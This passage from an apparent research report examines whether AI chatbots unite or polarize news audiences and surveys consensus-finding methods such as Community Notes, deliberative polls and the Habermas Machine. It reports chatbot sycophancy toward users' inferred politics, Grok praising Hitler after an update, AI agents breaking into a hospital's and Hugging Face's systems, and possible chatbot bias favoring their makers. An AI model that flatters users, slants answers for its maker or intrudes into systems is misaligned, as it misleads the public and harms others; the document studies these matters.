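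The two sides disagree less than they seem to. garrison also wants to fund right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and someone worried about polarization should welcome that, because it would give Republicans a messenger of their own. It is harder to decide whether to accept a famous Democrat's offer to lead the campaign. The extra attention could be worth the risk of polarization if the goal is a quick decision by a president who fears bad polls. But the climate evidence favors waiting for a Republican partner when a law has to outlast a change of government.

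Researchers could test whether a law's sponsors affect its support in each party by describing the same AI testing law to four random groups and naming a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor, one of each, or none. If Republicans liked the law less with a Democratic sponsor than with none, advocates would have reason to fear a backlash. The experiment could also show whether adding a Republican sponsor was enough to undo that effect.

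## Whether AI chatbots bring audiences together or drive them apart

Voters who hear that AI models need safety tests can now ask an AI chatbot whether that is true, instead of relying only on party leaders and editors to interpret the warning. So far, few people get much of their news from chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people used them for news each week in 2026, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent called them their main source.

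Most of these users already follow the news. Eighteen percent of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher in the youngest age group (17 percent) and among people who place themselves on the far left or far right (16 and 15 percent). Chatbots therefore seem unlikely to bring back the many people who have stopped following the news, but they could matter more among the politically committed.

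More people may turn to chatbots before an election. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Their estimate of chatbot use depended on the question. About 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot before the election to look up current affairs or political issues, but only 9 percent named chatbots when asked where they had got their political information.

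Surveys of chatbot use also miss people who read AI-written text elsewhere. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a search result when Google showed an AI summary. X users asked two chatbots to check facts almost 1.4 million times between March and September 2025, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*.

### Choosing, rewriting and answering

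An AI system can change the news people get in three ways, all often called personalization. Suppose Fox News and the *New York Times* both report that AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers. A system can choose stories, so that one user sees a report of the break-in and another sees a football score. It can rewrite their reports, for example as a short summary that is much the same for everyone who asks. Or it can answer two people's questions about the break-in differently because of what it has inferred about them.

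When chatbots choose stories, they affect who hears a warning at all, as social media feeds already do. When they rewrite stories, they might bring audiences closer together if summaries of the Fox and *Times* reports lose some of the differences between the originals. Tailored answers could push the two outlets' readers apart again, even if they use the same chatbot. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 35 percent of people who get news from chatbots used them to get the latest news, 34 percent asked for summaries and 42 percent asked follow-up questions. Follow-up questions probably give chatbots the most opportunity to tailor their answers.

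### The case for convergence

Dylan Matthews expects chatbots to bring people's views of reality closer together, as network television once did. Matthews gives the example of an argument on X about Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot and killed in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives in the argument. Chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. Matthews thinks this is because the companies train their models on much the same enormous body of text, and because a chatbot behaves basically the same for everyone until a user gives it some context.

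*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "a technocratising force" that returns influence to expert opinion. The Argument adds an economic reason: only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, researchers move between these companies, and newspapers and academic publishers are heavily overrepresented in the training data.

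Musk's attempts to change Grok show that a company can't easily train a chatbot out of mainstream views. In 2025 xAI updated Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims more freely. Within days it was praising Hitler, and the company had to undo many of the changes. But The Argument also cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy, though not on social issues.

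In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* journalist Burn-Murdoch tested the idea with survey data on policy preferences and beliefs. Grok nudged conversations toward the center-right, while the American models GPT and Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. All four drew people at the extremes toward the middle, even when they had information about a user's politics. Their answers also almost never supported conspiracy theories, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism.

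However, AI models simulated the users in this test. Writing in UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final opinion as a weighted average, 80 percent starting opinion and 20 percent chatbot's answer. Suppose two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot answers 45 to both. The formula moves them to 17 and 81, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot flatters them with answers of 20 and 80, they end up at 12 and 88, and the gap still shrinks, to 76. The formula brings users closer together whenever the chatbot's answers are less extreme than their opinions. The test is therefore useful for learning where chatbots' answers lie, but it doesn't show how far real people would move.

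Experiments with real people support the narrower claim that chatbots can bring people closer on facts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and the other on right-leaning ones such as Breitbart, and each was instructed to express the matching ideology. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, asked a chatbot about them and rated them again. Trust in false headlines fell just as much when the chatbot's politics seemed opposed to the participant's as when they seemed to match. A political match made a small difference only for true headlines that were far from the participant's views.

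According to early research cited by He and colleagues, Republicans on X tend to check facts with Grok rather than Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot. People with different politics might therefore use different chatbots but still learn many of the same facts. However, these experiments required everyone to consult a chatbot before rating a headline again, whereas outside the laboratory people can avoid a chatbot they distrust.

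Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 British participants research two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or ordinary web searches. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. The estimated difference between the methods was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for the effect of doing research at all. The plausible range for that difference, −0.09 to 0.13, extends beyond the ±0.05 the team had decided beforehand to treat as negligible, so chatbots may be somewhat better or worse than searching.

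*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, notes that the study covered only one country, one election and short sessions with a handful of models. The result is reassuring about misinformation. But if chatbots inform people about as well as search engines do, that alone is no reason to expect them to unite the public, since search engines did not.

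### What summaries do to the news

The effect of rewriting is easier to measure, because researchers can compare an article with its summary. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. They had three browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, summarize every article, producing 41,331 summaries. A language model then checked each summary sentence against the original article, and it agreed with human checkers on 94 percent of a sample of 880 sentences.

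On average, the articles supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted, often background information that tended to be true. Edge was the most accurate (88.3 percent) and Chrome the least (76.6 percent). Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

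Xia and colleagues cite two earlier audits with more worrying results, both from 2025. One was by the BBC and the other by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. The audits suggested that AI assistants can introduce errors, distort sources or credit them wrongly when people ask questions about the news. These results are compatible with those for browser summaries, because an assistant that answers a question has to find and combine sources, while a browser summary starts from a single article. Among people who get news from chatbots, follow-up questions are more common than summaries, so the earlier audits may be closer to what most of them experience, although models have improved since.

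The summaries also toned down the slant of 30.8 percent of politically slanted articles and left the rest as slanted as before. They added a slant to only 2.6 percent of neutral articles. The browsers treated articles about the two parties differently.

| Article's stance | Articles | Share whose stance the summaries toned down |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
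| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The original articles included about five hostile to Republicans for every favorable one. In the summaries, the ratio is between six and seven to one if the toned-down articles and the few neutral ones that gained a stance are left out. For Democrats the ratio hardly changes. Summaries can thus be milder than the news but tilt further against one party overall. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the articles express their views. For example, criticism in the form of a court ruling would survive a summary better than praise in the form of adjectives. Republican readers may not accept that explanation, and a summarizer they consider biased could not serve as a trusted referee.

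The effect on emotion may matter more for AI risk. The summaries reduced anger in 56.1 percent of angry articles but reduced fear in only 21.2 percent of fearful ones, and they added fear to 11.7 percent of articles that had none. A frightening report about AI-designed viruses would probably stay frightening, while an angry one about the company responsible would often become calmer. That could help readers in different parties discuss the report. But Xia and colleagues point out that readers also use emotional tone to judge how urgent a story is, so calmer news might draw less attention to AI risk. They did not test how readers reacted.

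Summaries also can't make up for what an outlet chose not to report. In Allaham and colleagues' study of AI coverage, right-leaning American sites wrote more about "woke" AI and left-leaning ones more about economic harm. People who read a summary of an article about "woke" AI, however neutral, won't learn from it that translators are also losing their jobs to AI.

Language models can introduce a slant when they rewrite text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that the models consistently changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics, even with explicit instructions to preserve the meaning.

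### How audiences could pull chatbots apart

Chatbots agree more about facts than about politics. Grok was close to its main rivals on ten polarizing statements, according to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*. But in a test that asked for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. When people rated chatbots' answers for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), liberals approved of every model's answers except Grok's more than conservatives did, though the lean varied by issue.

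These differences could grow. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible spiral in which liberals and conservatives choose different chatbots, each chatbot learns from its own users, and the growing differences lead still more people to choose a chatbot based on their politics.

The evidence that people choose chatbots by politics comes from a 2026 working paper by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and others, which Törnberg and colleagues summarize. In the paper's experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which system to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one, even though the later task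 paid people for accuracy. People also returned to a system they had previously preferred 71 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random. They may have done so out of habit or because they liked its answers.

The next step is learning from users. Developers often train a chatbot on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Törnberg and colleagues imitated this process with two copies of each of three openly available models. One copy learned from simulated users who were 90 percent Democrats, and the other from simulated users who were 90 percent Republicans. The model generated eight answers to each of 500 survey questions that divide the parties. Simulated users then marked the answer most popular with their party as better and the least popular as worse, based on Pew survey results.

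The researchers then gave both copies of each model 160 partisan questions that were not in the training. The two copies chose different answers to 12.1 percent of the questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team repeated the whole process five times for each model, and every time the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, a model would have a 1 in 32 chance of leaning that way all five times. Qwen's copies also diverged on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training entirely, but the other two models' copies did so less consistently.

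Real feedback would probably have a much weaker effect. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral. The simulated users were also more uniform than real people. If 55 percent of Republicans preferred one of two answers, every simulated Republican preferred it. The team also did not train two copies on identical feedback for comparison, so some of the differences may be random.

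An audience split 90 to 10 is also much more lopsided than the choice experiment suggests. In a market with two chatbots and two equally large parties, a 20-point gap would mean that 60 percent of each party chose the chatbot closer to its politics, so each chatbot's audience would be split 60 to 40.

Törnberg and colleagues joined the two steps in a simulation with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Positions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and users tend to choose chatbots close to their own position. After each round, every chatbot moves according to a simple rule:

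new position = old position + 0.05 × (users' average − old position) − 0.01 × old position

The middle term pulls a chatbot toward its users, and the last term pulls it back toward neutral, as a company might try to do with its own chatbot. If its audience never changed, a chatbot would settle at five-sixths of its users' average position. The simulated left- and right-leaning groups average −0.4 and 0.4, so an audience that is 90 percent left-leaning averages −0.32 and would draw the chatbot to about −0.27. An audience that is 60 percent left-leaning averages −0.08 and would draw it to about −0.07.

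However, a chatbot's audience does change. A chatbot that moves left attracts more left-leaning users, whose feedback pulls it further left. In the main simulation, small initial differences between chatbots grew large, and the chatbots nearly always kept their original left-to-right order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that chatbots no longer learned from their own users, most of the divergence disappeared.

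This outcome depends on how strongly people care about a chatbot's politics. The choice experiment allows a range of values for this, within which the differences between chatbots can grow or fade, and the main simulation assumes a value near the top. No one in the study chose between the copies trained on Democrats and Republicans, so it is unknown whether the differences are noticeable enough to make users switch.

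Pooling feedback from all users might prevent the spiral. In a test on a very small model, copies trained on separate audiences gave different answers to 31.9 percent of questions. As the researchers replaced more of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population, this fell to 21.3, 16.9, 10.0 and finally 3.8 percent. They ran each setting only once in this test, and another run with the same settings as the first had produced 26.9 percent, so a difference of a few points means little, but the overall fall of 28 points is much harder to explain by chance.

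A company can pool its own users' feedback fairly easily. But if conservatives use one company's chatbot and liberals use another's, the companies would have to share data or agree on a common standard, and someone would have to decide whose preferences the standard reflects. A company could also make a partisan chatbot on purpose. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots on conservative social media sites had begun to divide the market, though they performed unevenly.

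### One chatbot, different answers

Two people who use the same chatbot may get different answers. One reason is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model.

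ChatGPT's answers can vary with a user's politics even if the user doesn't state a party. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom-instruction features, then asked it about other topics. The answers changed with the political views ChatGPT could infer. Its answers to a user with no stated views were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

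Sycophancy could turn a small disagreement about AI risk into a large one. Suppose one neighbor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another thinks the chance is 40 percent. Both ask the same chatbot, which tells the first yes and the second no. Its answers carry no information, because it agrees with whatever each user already leans toward. But if both neighbors believe it is right 80 percent of the time, they will treat its answer as having a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, the first neighbor's estimate rises to 86 percent and the second's falls to 14, which widens the gap between them from 20 points to about 71.

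Someone who knew that a chatbot agreed with everyone would ignore its answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, analyzes an AI that balances accuracy against pleasing the person it advises. Users who understand this can filter out the flattery, but they still learn less than they would from a franker adviser. Those who underestimate the flattery mistake political agreement for information.

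Sycophancy may do less damage to people's grasp of facts. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed a chatbot to support whatever the user believed. Its users learned about as much as people who used the ordinary version. The test of the six models used survey questions about opinions, many of which have no correct answer, and a chatbot may adapt its opinions to a user more readily than its facts. But the sessions were short, and Matthews worries most about the few users whose long conversations lead a chatbot to support delusions.

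Companies have some reason to limit sycophancy. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes how OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that had made its chatbot too agreeable. But companies also have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy. The same article cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though these chatbots left them less informed. Tailoring could also reduce the pressure on chatbots to drift apart, because a company that gives each party answers it likes can keep users from both. In Törnberg and colleagues' exploratory test, Mistral's answers changed most with the user's stated party, and its two copies had diverged least. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. With so few models, this may be a coincidence.

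Private conversations also do little to create common knowledge, even if every answer is identical, because users can't see what a chatbot has told anyone else. Grok's replies on X are an exception, because both sides of an argument can read the answer and know that the other side can too, at least if they are following the conversation.

### When every chatbot makes the same mistake

If a few similar chatbots brought people together, people could agree on something false. The American newspapers that wrongly reported a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin were separate companies, but they all relied on one source. Chatbots could fail in the same way if they learn from the same texts or search the same websites.

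AI chatbots may already have brought some audiences together in Japan. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, though there were other left-wing parties. They traced this to which websites the models could read. Major Japanese news outlets blocked AI systems, while the Communist Party's site was unusually open. A voter who compared two chatbots' advice would have found that they agreed, and probably felt more confident in it.

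Such agreement can be misleading. Suppose each of five chatbots answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time. The majority is right 94 percent of the time if the chatbots make their mistakes independently, but only 80 percent of the time, no better than a single chatbot, if they all copy the same source.

People also seem willing to believe a chatbot when it is wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, participants changed their trust in headlines even when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive. When a newspaper makes a mistake, readers can at least expect a rival to correct it, but a rival chatbot can't do that if its sources have the same gap.

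A chatbot that follows expert opinion will be right more often than most social media posts, but it will repeat the experts' mistakes. In February 2020 it would probably have told people that the coronavirus would be contained, as officials were suggesting. Williams accepts that experts can be wrong and that chatbots may reduce the variety of views people encounter, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*. Where experts disagree about AI risk, an honest chatbot would have to say so. That could help people agree on what the experts dispute, but it wouldn't settle who is right.

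Low trust in chatbots currently limits both their benefits and their dangers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 percent of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37 percent trusted most news in general. Among people who used chatbots, 44 percent trusted news from them. These users may trust chatbots because they have found them reliable, or they may have started using them because they already trusted them.

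### What chatbots tell people about AI

The companies that make chatbots have a financial interest in what people believe about AI. A company that fears regulation would gain if its chatbot played down the dangers of AI, while one that wants to advertise the power of its models might gain if its chatbot played them up. Rival companies also share some interests, such as avoiding expensive safety rules, so all their chatbots could be biased in favor of the industry, and comparing their answers would not reveal the bias.

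People may be less suspicious of chatbots than of the companies behind them. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Among British voters in Luettgau and colleagues' survey who had used chatbots for political information, 62 percent considered the chatbots politically neutral. The countries and questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But someone who would dismiss a safety claim in a company's press release might accept the same claim from its chatbot.

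A small change in how a chatbot describes AI accidents would be harder to notice than Grok's praise of Hitler. Chatbots do not automatically favor their makers, though. In Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. Promptfoo sells tools for testing AI, and the models it examined are now old. Grok was also the most likely to disagree with the other models in general, so its harshness toward Musk's companies may have been part of that pattern. Opinions about a company are also different from opinions about whether its technology is dangerous.

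A better test would use incidents that embarrassed particular companies, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers could ask every major chatbot how serious each incident was and what it implies about AI risk. If OpenAI's chatbot rated OpenAI's incidents as less serious than rival chatbots did, but gave similar ratings to other companies' incidents, bias in OpenAI's favor would be a likely explanation. Detecting a bias shared by the whole industry would require comparing the answers with an outside standard, such as the assessments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers could also vary the user's stated party to see whether Democrats and Republicans get the same account of the danger, and repeat the test after each major chatbot update.

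## Methods for finding agreement across divided groups

Even if no newspaper, broadcaster or chatbot has everyone's trust, a society can look for statements that opposing groups accept. Social media companies, political scientists and AI researchers have tried this. Some of their methods find existing agreement, and others try to create it.

### How Community Notes selects a note

The method with the largest audience is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

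An early version published notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful. Volunteers tend to approve of notes from their own side, so this favored whichever side turned up in greater numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement they had built at Twitter, as X was then called. It predicts how a rater *u* will rate a note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

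predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the overall tendency of raters to find notes helpful, iᵤ is this rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last term, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint, is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that in practice these viewpoints closely follow political ideology. Whether X publishes a note depends only on iₙ, which had to reach 0.40 in the 2022 version.

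Suppose a post claims that a video shows AI-controlled drones attacking a town. Note A links to the film the video comes from. Note B calls the post scaremongering by people who hate American industry. 100 volunteers rate both notes, of whom 90 are on the right (viewpoint +1) and 10 are on the left (−1). The overall mean is 0.2, and every rater has a leniency of 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
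| General helpfulness (iₙ) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Predicted rating on the right | 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.70 | 0.2 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Predicted rating on the left | 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0 |
| Expected "helpful" ratings out of 100 | 69 | 72 |
| Does X publish it? | Yes | No |

Note B would win a simple vote, but X publishes Note A.

The software has to estimate all these numbers from the ratings. It looks for values that reproduce the ratings well, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on general helpfulness as on viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to shared politics unless both sides like a note.

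### Effect, speed and coverage

In a survey experiment in April 2022, seeing a highly rated note made Twitter users about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round, Wojcik and colleagues compared the new formula with the 84 percent rule. Democrats found the new formula's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

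Outside researchers have also found that notes reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way but whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note was attached, a post gained 45.7 percent fewer new reposts than expected. Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only 11.4 percent and views by 5.7 percent, because much of the spread came before the note.

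Notes arrive late partly because volunteers have to write them and then wait for ratings. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that the first correction in the replies to a misleading post came after a median of about six minutes, while the first note was written after 9.7 hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that ratings took a further 7.2 hours for health posts. Replies are faster, but they don't show whether people on both sides accept the correction.

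Most proposed notes are never published. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined the system's first four years, to January 2025. Only 13.55 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever had one published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Volunteers wrote 90 notes on a post of Donald Trump's police mugshot with a caption about election interference, more than on any other post, but X had published none of them.

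These figures are probably out of date, because X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, though people still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes published each day had risen by 86 percent a year later. SpaceXAI's own AI writer supplied 52 percent of published notes in June 2026.

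Li and Bakker tested a different AI writer on X for three months. On a scale from 0 to 1, its notes scored about 0.10 higher than human-written notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and did better on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easier to find.

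### Truths that one side rejects

Cross-group approval works best on subjects that do not divide people. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that notes about scams easily win approval from both sides, while published notes with a strong political lean often concern Serbian or French politics or cite Israeli news. The formula gives low scores both to false notes that everyone rejects and to true notes that one side strongly dislikes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, warns that it may neglect contentious claims that can be checked. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) similarly reports that polarizing posts seem less likely to receive a note both sides approve. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 American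 election never reached the public.

This limits what Community Notes can do for AI risk. It could expose a film scene passed off as footage of a drone attack, because people on the left and right can both recognize the film, but it could do much less about a post that calls fears of AI a hoax, because that question cannot be settled by linking to a source. The more partisan AI becomes, the fewer notes about it are likely to pass.

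A published fact-checking note does not reconcile people. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found 13 percent more anger and 16 percent more moral outrage in the replies to a post after a note appeared. A 2026 study found no detectable drop in misleading posts by users who had been corrected (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*).

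Organized groups can also interfere with note ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note, which lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the note to lose its status, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations in which a small share of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

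X publishes the formula and the ratings, so outsiders can check how it chose a note. Few newspapers offer anything similar. But open code may not reassure someone who distrusts Musk when one of his companies both runs the system and supplies half the notes. Participation is also uneven. About 228,000 people wrote notes in the first four years, and one apparently automated account wrote 33,186 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams.

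### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, try to create agreement where none exists, which Community Notes can't do. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the survey again. A citizens' assembly also selects people at random, but it usually meets for longer and votes on recommendations.

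In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 percent before the event to 40 percent after it. A control group at home answered the same questions, which helps rule out the news as the cause. Few other methods have moved partisan opinion this far, though the survey right after the event couldn't show how long the change would last.

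Meta held a deliberative poll on AI with Stanford University in October 2023. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, discussed chatbots in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered surveys before and after. In the final survey, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact. Majorities also accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a machine. But the forum dealt with chatbot design, so its results are little help on questions about biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

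In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days hearing expert witnesses and considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They favored accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice. A poll that only asked whether AI should be "explainable" would have missed this distinction.

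Deliberation changes only the people who take part. Even if each of the 500 voters in Texas had persuaded 100 others, they would have reached only 50,000 people in a country where more than 150 million vote. An assembly therefore needs other people to trust its conclusions. In Ireland in 2017, 64 percent of the voting members of a citizens' assembly favored allowing abortion without a specific reason, and a year later 66 percent of voters repealed the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, and the public may have been moving that way already. But the result suggests that a small random group can at least show politicians what a wider public might accept.

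Whoever runs an assembly chooses the question, the briefing papers and the experts. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) mentions that some people might dismiss technology companies' funding of democratic experiments as "democracy-washing". An assembly on AI run by Meta would face that suspicion, while one run by safety campaigners would face suspicion of favouring regulation. It would help if supporters and opponents of regulation jointly approved the briefing papers, though they might not be able to agree on any.

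### Statements written by AI

Assemblies are slow and expensive. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues add that people who debate face to face may try to win instead of looking for a position everyone can accept. An AI mediator might avoid both problems.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in the 2024 *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Some of the team had published a prototype in 2022, but work on AI-written group statements usually starts from the larger 2024 study.

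Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement.

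The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the AI could replace a skilled mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. The statements that worked best kept to the majority's position but included points from people who disagreed.

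A single statement can still hide a split. Later work on "generative social choice", which Lazar and Manuali describe, produces several statements so that a sizable group with a shared view gets its own. In one test, 84 percent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". This method represents the disagreement accurately but does not reduce it.

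People can also approve of the same text without agreeing about the issue. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 issues they strongly disagreed about, including abortion and gun control. The answers that most often won high and equal approval gave each side one short paragraph. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average, and it was less than 10 percent below their approval of answers that took their own side.

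The researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Equal approval across groups is a poor guide to facts. If tests showed that an AI model could help a novice make a virus, the most widely acceptable answer might be that experts disagree, even if they agreed. Training chatbots on pooled feedback from all parties would carry the same risk.

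Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. People with conflicting interests and unequal power need a fair and open procedure for settling their conflict, and a well-written statement is no substitute. A software executive and a translator might both endorse the sentence "Companies should introduce AI responsibly," but they would probably disagree about a proposed tax on automation. Agreeing on a specific rule for different reasons is much more useful than agreeing on a vague sentence. Lazar and Manuali see a better role for language models in informal public debate, where they could help people find information and hold leaders to account.

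### Rewriting headlines

News outlets could also use AI to make their reports more acceptable to the other side. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tried this with ten opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC and the line of text under each. They chose the headlines that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least.

In the first experiment, an OpenAI model replaced emotional words in headlines with milder ones, so that Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism". The 176 conservative participants found the new headlines no more trustworthy or complete than the originals, and they were no more open to the writer's point of view.

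In the second experiment, the model was allowed to rephrase whole sentences in a style suited to conservatives. For example, a "license to discriminate" became an order "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals' trust rose by 0.16 points, so the new wording did not alienate the channel's usual audience. The gains are modest, but they came from changing only a sentence or two.

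The rewriting may also have changed the message. When other conservatives compared the old and new versions, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the word swaps. One example in the model's instructions turned the warning "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into a report of growing concern over unlawful actions. If an editor rewrote "This AI model could help terrorists make a virus" in the same way, more readers might trust the headline, but fewer would learn what the danger was.

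Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers. All six AI models they used predicted that the word swaps would work, and three wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the deeper rewriting. This is another reason to be cautious about Burn-Murdoch's test of chatbots, in which AI models simulated the users.

### Shared expert assessment

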